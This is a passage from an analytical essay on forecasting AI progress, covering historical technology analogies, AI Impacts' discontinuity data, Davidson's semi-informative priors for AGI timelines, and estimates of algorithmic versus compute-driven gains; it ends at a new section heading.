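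They are less convincing about ChatGPT's growth. Its user numbers only doubled, to about 200 million, in the year after its fast start, and they take this as a sign that curious people had signed up first. That may be so, but growth continued, and by early 2026 leading AI systems had more than three times that many weekly users.

The effects on work are much harder to see. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, examined job creation and job losses at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. They found no detectable difference in either between industries more exposed to language models and the rest. This agrees with the survey in which most executives reported no effect so far.

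This is only weak evidence for slow diffusion, because gradual adoption could hide an effect on hours. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, an efficiency gain that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI, cuts hours by only 0.25%, and they recover after about seven years. A dip that small would look the same in the data as no effect. Esposito and Zhang also cite studies of new businesses, which found that business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a firm. Most of that evidence consists of applications and registrations, which may not lead to jobs.

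A new technology has little effect on national output while the industries using it are small. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, and the IMF (2025) explains that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to make much difference. If an industry makes up 3% of output and becomes 10% more productive, national output rises by 0.3%. We would therefore expect weak productivity figures in 2026 whether AI will bring gains after a long delay, as the dynamo did, will turn out to be a disappointment, or is about to have large effects very quickly.

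### The opposite analogy: growth that accelerates

Over most of the farming era, world output probably grew by about 0.1% a year or less, taking 700 years or more to double. In recent decades it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling in under 25 years. Economic growth of 2% or 3% a year is therefore recent, and the rate could change again.

David Roodman turned this observation into a model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without the random shocks that he added, the core of such a model is

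dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

where Y is output and a and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. With b equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 100 years, the next take 50, 25 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 200 years, and output goes to infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median date was 2047. He did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent history suggests.

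In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an earlier curve of this kind to world population and calculated, partly in fun, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, with a little over eight billion people alive and the population growing by less than 1% a year. The curve had matched many centuries of estimates, but within a decade of its publication the population growth rate peaked and began to fall.

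The best argument for taking the growth analogy seriously is that AI could restore the feedback loop that once made economic growth accelerate. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restart the loop. If machines can replace human workers, including researchers, output can again be used to make more workers. He judged it plausible that world output would grow by over 30% a year at some point this century.

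Davidson's argument passes Bartha's test better than Roodman's curve does, because Davidson identifies the cause of past acceleration and the condition under which that cause would return. That condition is hard to meet, because even a few important tasks that still need people could hold back the whole economy. The history of growth also gives no information about when machines will be able to replace human workers.

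Ben Garfinkel questioned the historical data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Figures for world population thousands of years ago are little better than guesses, and economists estimate early output largely by multiplying those guesses by an assumed income near subsistence. These data make it hard to distinguish smooth acceleration from long periods of steady growth with two jumps, one for farming and one for industry. A further speed-up would continue an old trend if the acceleration was smooth. But if there were two jumps, each had its own causes, and a forecaster needs independent grounds to expect a third.

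### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom set off the next. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942.

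People often tell this story to show that AI could arrive while experts are still dismissing it. It shows that a leading expert can be wrong about something only nine years away, but not how often this happens, because people rarely tell stories about experts who were right to dismiss an idea. Nuclear physicists have also made the opposite mistake. In 1955 Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to draw controlled energy from nuclear fusion within two decades, but they did not.

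### How honest analysts end up with different cases

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes three inventions that AI might resemble. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because people kept finding new uses for it. The microscope improved research itself, and so led to further inventions. An economist who studies offices may pick the dynamo because she sees AI as a tool that firms must learn to use, while a colleague who studies laboratories may pick the microscope, which brings him closer to Davidson's view. They would need evidence about AI, rather than more history, to settle their disagreement.

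Analysts who compare AI with the same earlier technology can still get different dates, depending on which event in that technology's history they match to the arrival of AI. In the table, the arrival of AI is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and each date is that month plus the lag from an earlier technology.

| Event matched to ChatGPT's release | Productivity surge began | Lag | Implied date for AI |
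|---|---|---|---|
| A factory first uses an electric motor, 1884 | 1919 | 35 years | 2057 |
| Utilities begin to sell cheap power, 1914–1917 | 1919 | 2–5 years | 2024–2027 |
| First US delivery of a commercial computer, 1951 | About 1995 | 44 years | 2066 |
| First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | About 1995 | 18 years | 2040 |

A fairer comparison would fix these choices before anyone looked at the results. The analyst would first define the outcome, for instance the number of years until a technology adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. The analyst would then set a rule for including cases, based on features that plausibly affect the lag, such as whether users need new buildings. The comparison would include every technology that meets the rule, even those that never had that effect, and would measure the lag from the same kind of event for each. The analyst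 would also state in advance what result in AI would count against the comparison.

The hardest part would be deciding which technologies to include. Economists have proposed so many "general purpose technologies", from the waterwheel to the laser, that David and Wright worried about the concept "getting out of hand". But a forecaster who wants a rate needs a long list. Suppose AI is a typical member of the class, so that its lag is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With n earlier cases, the chance that AI turns out faster or slower than all of them is 2/(n + 1). If the only cases are the electric motor and the personal computer, that chance is two in three. To reduce it to one in ten, the forecaster would need 19 cases.

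## How often do technologies jump, and how often do long projects succeed?

The electric motor took decades to deliver its benefits, but estimating how often that happens requires a count of many cases. If 12 of 38 technologies had some feature, the estimated rate is 32%. If the 38 had been a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 19% and 47%.

### Measuring a jump in years

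A *discontinuity* is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate. If discontinuities are common, forecasters should allow for AI capabilities that arrive well ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. If the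 earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point far from the fitted line is not very surprising.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities across 20 of the 38 trends. Fourteen of these were both large and robust. Ten events caused those fourteen, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
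| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
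| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several possible reasons for the jump: a new source of energy, a huge rise in research spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

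Some jumps came from gradual progress that didn't count until it passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane had that range until 1919, and by then aeroplanes could cross about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks anyone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in 1957.

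The size of a jump also depends on how progress is measured and which curve is fitted to past progress. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship sizes, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for their faster-than-exponential growth.

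Many famous inventions, including penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin, caused no robust discontinuity on the measures that AI Impacts tried. Only two of the trends it studied concerned AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of trend, but the trend before it covered only two years.

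### Why the 32% is too high

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, collecting about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching online for graphs with abrupt changes, and offering rewards (for a strong example, $50 to $500, according to Discover Magazine). AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that this skewed the sample heavily towards large jumps, and the group regards its rates as a loose upper bound.

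To see how large the bias could be, suppose there are 1,000 trends and 50 of them (5%) contain a large jump. Because jumps are memorable, people suggest 30 of those 50 but only 60 of the other 950. A third of the 90 suggestions then contain a jump, which is more than six times the true rate. Nobody can correct the 32% for this bias, because the real numbers are unknown. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because AI Impacts studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

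Rates per year are just as uncertain. On average across the trends, a large, robust discontinuity occurred in about 0.1% of years, or once in a thousand years. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, the rate fell to about 0.02%, because some records cover thousands of years with very little data. At 0.1% a year, a given measure has about a 1% chance of jumping in the next ten years, but someone who followed 50 independent measures over the same period would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one jump. Anyone who asks whether AI will advance in a jump therefore needs to specify the measure.

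AI Impacts found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend for everything else, so progress on what people want from a technology may be smoother than progress on one of its features.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that progress will return to its old rate.

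### Starting from a record of failure

AGI has no record of past values from which to measure a jump, so forecasting its date requires a different kind of base rate. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI research. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not yet been developed. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

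The answer is a *prior*, a probability that someone holds before considering further evidence, which here means everything about how AI systems work and what they can do. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is evidence that this chance is low, so the forecaster lowers their estimate of it.

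Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible value of the unknown yearly chance of success as equally likely. The rule gave a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Even after 64 years of failure, it gave a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, so Davidson let the forecaster choose a lower first-year probability.

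Write that probability as 1/(b + 1), as if the forecaster had already seen one success and b failures. After m real failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(b + m + 1), and the chance of failure is (b + m)/(b + m + 1). The chance of failure in the year after that is (b + m + 1)/(b + m + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for n years, almost everything cancels, leaving (b + m)/(b + m + n). The chance of at least one success in the next n years is therefore

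n/(b + m + n)

By 2026, researchers had tried for 70 years without building AGI. If the first-year probability was 1/300, then b is 299, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. If it was 1/100, then b is 99, and the chance is 10/(99 + 70 + 10), or 5.6%.

| First-year probability | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
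| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower an extreme optimist's expectations but barely change a sceptic's. That record alone therefore can't justify putting the chance of AGI in the next ten years below 1%. Within this model, anyone who gives so low a chance must have believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

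A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation on the forum LessWrong, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so assigning it a probability means nothing. A fair answer, given in Davidson's report, is that a first-year probability of 1/300 is another way of expressing a 25% chance that a field like AI succeeds within 100 years, and people can have a sensible opinion about that. If they hold the 25% fixed, it makes no difference whether a trial lasts a year or a month.

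The model also oddly makes AGI more likely in 1956 than in any later year. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, again holding the chance within 100 years at 25%. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later. Davidson assumed nothing about how many achievements remain, and a forecaster who knew that many were still missing would get a lower figure.

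### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He took 4.3% a year, the long-run growth of American research, as the normal pace. He then chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that pace would get the same result as when trials were calendar years. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and at that rate a calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would at the normal pace.

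In the worked example with a first-year probability of 1/300, the 70 years of failure now count as about 174, and the next ten years count as about 25. The chance of AGI in those ten years is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5.0%, nearly twice the earlier answer. Counting more past failures lowers the chance, but b stays at 299, so the extra attempts in the coming decade raise it by more.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train any system. To use this definition, Davidson had to estimate how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a certain image-recognition score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

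He also had to forecast spending. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the conservative figure within about two years.

These are Davidson's published chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

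| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns start from first-year probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100. The last column ignores all failures before 2000, on the theory that AGI had no real chance until computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Part of the 15% in the central column also comes from late starting dates, which Davidson gave half the weight when he counted compute.

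He combined the three definitions, assumed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025, which is what happened.

### The reference class problem

Davidson's results depend most on the first-year probability, which he estimated from several reference classes. This raises the *reference class problem*, which is that any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event determines which rate to use. Someone insuring a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons could use the death rate of smokers or that of runners. The death rate of smokers who run marathons would fit better, but there are few such people, and the narrowest class contains only the customer.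 Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, although people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as frequency.

Davidson used four classes. In the table, the ten-year chances apply the formula to his first-year probabilities after 70 years of failure.

| AGI as an example of | First-year probability | Chance in the next ten years |
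|---|---|---|
| An ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to develop | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| A high-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |
| A development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| A notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

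Davidson thought ambitious technologies were the most relevant reference class. His evidence was a list of 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes overstates how often such efforts succeed, and he tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate of 1/300 a year. He also set a lower bound of 1/3,000 a year, which gives a 0.3% chance over ten years.

Davidson set the limit for high-impact technologies by checking whether his model's predictions were plausible. He supposed that scientists were trying to build ten such technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the model would predict several technological revolutions per decade, which he found implausible. He assumed that there had been only two transformative developments in history, so his rate for those rests on almost no data.

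Mathematical conjectures had the best data of the four classes, because AI Impacts had measured how long they stay open. But Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and he considered this class the least informative. The classes that more closely resembled building AGI had poorer data.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings of customers predicted deaths well and adjust the rest, but nobody can do that for the arrival of AGI because it will happen at most once.

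### When evidence about AI should take over

A prior is useful because it shows how strong the other evidence has to be. Someone who starts from a 5% chance of AGI within ten years and now believes 50% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as it would be otherwise. To reach 90%, they need evidence that is 171 times as likely. A forecaster who can't point to evidence that strong is probably overconfident.

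Davidson noted that a prior would be pointless for predicting the release of the next iPhone once Apple had announced the date. A prior is also less useful when people can measure progress towards the goal or watch for clear precursors to it. He deliberately left out everything that AI systems had achieved. The person in isolation would therefore reach the same 5% in 2026 whether computers still struggled to recognise a face or could hold conversations and write working software, as they now do.

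There is now plenty of direct evidence of AI progress. For example, the score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled in the about two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Such scores deserve more weight than the completion times of 11 older research efforts because they are about AI itself. They don't measure the distance to AGI, though, and GPT-5's zero for storing new memories is a reason to doubt the very earliest dates for AGI.

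Suppose a forecaster judges that the progress of 2025 and 2026 was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. A prior of 2.6% then becomes 21%, and a prior of 5.6% becomes 37%. If the forecaster judges that the progress was only three times as likely, the results are 7.5% and 15%. How the forecaster interprets recent progress therefore matters more than whether they start from 1/300 or 1/100. A prior that uses compute as its unit already includes the growth in compute, so the forecaster must not count that growth again as evidence.

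## What does the history of AI research say about why AI improved?

AI companies train their models with far more computing power than they did ten years ago, and with better methods and data. A forecaster needs to know how much each contributed to the improvement in AI, because they could slow down at different times. If nearly all the improvement came from extra computing power, progress depends on companies continuing to buy chips. If most of it came from better methods, progress could survive a shortage of chips for as long as researchers keep finding ideas.

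### How to measure a better method

*Algorithmic progress* lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers usually express it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed result. Suppose a model needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in 2022, and another needed 125 units to reach it in 2024. The requirement halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 2024 model has an *effective compute* of 1,000 units, because the old methods would have needed that much. Despite its name, algorithmic progress normally includes better training data, which also reduces the compute needed.

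Developers rarely aim for the same score year after year, so researchers fit a curve to whatever models exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the text in standard collections. In simplified form, they added a term for better algorithms to the usual scaling law:

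error = a × (C × gᵗ)⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute, t is the number of years since the start, and g is the yearly gain from algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every eight months. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 times. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms over the whole period.

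*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and found a gain of about six times a year, higher than the 2024 study's estimate. The difference does not prove that algorithmic progress sped up, because benchmark scores also reflect what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, which the 2024 study mostly could not capture.

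These gains multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. If compute grows fourfold in a year, that is two doublings, and an algorithmic gain of 2.8 times adds one and a half. Algorithms then account for 1.5 of 3.5 doublings, or 43%. The table gives the share for other combinations. The tenfold gain is a rumour about AI companies that Davidson (2026) mentions in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

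| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share if compute doubles each year | Algorithms' share if compute quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 60% | 43% |
| 6 times | 72% | 56% |
| 10 times | 77% | 62% |

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms. Most of the values in the table fall in or near that range, so people who agree on the range may still disagree widely about the underlying rates.

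### Two inputs that grow together

Estimates like these rest on less information than the number of models suggests. Suppose that training compute has quadrupled every year and that a benchmark score has risen steadily:

| Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 |

Ana thinks that each quadrupling of compute adds 10 points and that methods have not improved. Ben thinks that each quadrupling adds 4 points and that better methods add 6 points a year. Carla thinks that better methods add 10 points a year and that compute adds nothing. All three views fit the table exactly. If a is the effect of a quadrupling and b is the yearly effect of methods, the score in year t is 10 + (a + b)t, and the data show only that a + b equals 10. More years of data with the same pattern would not separate a from b. Statisticians call this an *identification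 problem*.

The three disagree about the future, though. If compute stops growing in year 3, Ana expects no further progress, Ben expects 6 points a year and Carla expects 10. Training a model with year-3 methods but only 4 units of compute could settle the disagreement, because Ana predicts it would score 20, Ben 32 and Carla 40.

Developers increase their compute at different rates, so some models use unusually large or small amounts for their release date. This variation isn't random, because a company that can afford an exceptionally large training run can usually afford exceptionally good researchers too. A regression may therefore overestimate the effect of compute by including some of the researchers' contribution.

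### Retraining the old methods

Experiments can separate the effect of more compute from the effect of newer methods. In an *ablation*, researchers remove one improvement from a model, retrain it with everything else unchanged, and measure how much worse it performs. They can also train an entire old method with modern amounts of compute, which nobody could afford when the method was new.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used ablations and the wider literature to try to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure based on the 2024 study. The ablations, all on small models, covered the best-known improvements and explained less than a factor of ten. Improvements from the wider literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

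They found most of it by running experiments at different scales. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a design that processes all the words in a passage at once. Before then, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read one word after another. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as both got more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extended that pattern to the largest models of 2023 and added the other improvements, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer. Most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same gain at every scale.

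This result means that the gain of 2.8 times a year does not apply equally to models of all sizes. Someone training a small model has benefited much less from the past decade of research than someone training a huge one. The large total gain also depends on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a leading 2023 model.

When the value of a method depends on scale, there may be no single correct way to split the credit. In this invented example, the score rises from 10 to 30:

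| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 12 | 30 |

The new method adds 2 points if a developer adopts it before adding compute, and 10 points if the developer adopts it afterwards. Compute accounts for the rest of the 20-point gain, so even with perfect data, an analyst could defend either split.

Davidson, also using invented numbers, shows how the choice affects a company's own figures. Suppose the company used 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Now suppose the company trains a model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the 2026 methods are 2.5 times as efficient. The second calculation is the right one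 for estimating what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Data may have mattered more than design, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, they found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. The combined gain was 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below the 2.8 times a year in the 2024 study. A lower figure would be expected if the benefits grow with scale, although the two studies also measured different things. The effects of data and recipe were mostly independent, so the share credited to each depends little on which is counted first.

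A training run of 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth the size of one of 10²⁶. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of many design improvements. Large training runs tend to break down, and much research has gone into preventing that. If a run can't finish without a particular improvement, an ablation can't give a sensible figure for how much efficiency the improvement adds.

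Outside analysts can miss this kind of work entirely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at the same share of their maximum speed year after year. Keeping that share constant takes a lot of engineering as clusters of chips get bigger, but this work appears in the statistics as growth in compute.

### What the companies' own figures add

Only the companies know exactly how they trained their best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

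The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the very largest Claude models could still have used more. Nesov had guessed that training the Claude Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and halved the guess after the announcement. A similar correction came earlier, when a writer quoted by Willison (2025) reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

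Overestimates of training compute hide algorithmic progress only if they become proportionally larger over time. If outsiders put every model's compute at three times the true figure, they would still get its growth right. But suppose effective compute grew twelvefold in a year. An analyst who thinks training compute quadrupled will attribute a factor of three to algorithms. If training compute in fact only doubled, algorithms contributed a factor of six.

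Kaplan's statement deserves a lot of weight, because Anthropic can compare its old and new methods directly. But he made it while arguing that training compute is a poor basis for limits on AI, and outsiders can't check the split without figures for individual models. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with the rest of what he wrote, because although a single training run may need less compute than outsiders thought, researchers use much more to find out which methods work.

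*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵. In this model, quadrupling research compute while labour stayed the same would make progress 1.9 times as fast. So some of what analysts call algorithmic progress is an indirect effect of compute. The identification problem also affects estimates of how much AI itself speeds up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

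Some of the published figures come close to a natural experiment. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers then improve the model in other ways, notably by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports these figures from OpenAI's loss data and from Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores:

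| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text but scored below o1 and o3. Most of the difference must therefore come from something after pretraining, probably reinforcement learning. Better methods don't explain the whole gain, because reinforcement learning takes compute, and so do the long chains of reasoning that these models write before they answer. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that the extra compute used when answering is a likely cause of the recent speed-up in AI progress.

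Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. This is a simpler explanation than the one many people give for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that its researchers now get help from AI, because AI was too weak to have caused OpenAI's earlier acceleration. The data are sparse, and two similar changes of pace can have different causes, but the staggered timing is more informative than one smooth trend for the whole industry.

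The most recent change is harder to explain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Larger training runs, better data and better designs could each produce such a fall, and we can't tell from the curve which one did.

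### Did the winning ideas win on merit?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that throughout the history of AI, researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, and in speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from data displaced programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

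Sutton's claim is about which methods benefit from compute, so it does not imply that methods are unimportant. The LSTM experiments fit it well, because the transformer's advantage was greatest with the most compute. But Sutton chose examples that suited the argument. A proper test would take all the methods that researchers in some field considered promising in, say, 2000, sort them by how much human knowledge they contained, and retrain them at several scales. If Sutton is right, the advantage of the knowledge-heavy methods should shrink as compute grows. The test would have to include general methods that failed, even though few people remember them.

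Sara Hooker offered a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win out over a better one because it suits the chips and software of its time. Researchers had the main ingredients of modern image recognition by 1989, but they became dominant only after 2012, when people ran them on graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 system that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

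Sutton and Hooker would both expect neural networks to do well on graphics chips. They differ about methods that need few operations but perform them in an irregular order, which these chips handle badly. If one of those methods beat the transformer on hardware designed for that method, Hooker's explanation would gain a lot of support. Hardly anyone runs this test, because designing a chip costs too much to risk on an unproven idea. Hooker gives the same reason for why methods that lose out don't recover.

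### A few large insights or many small ones?

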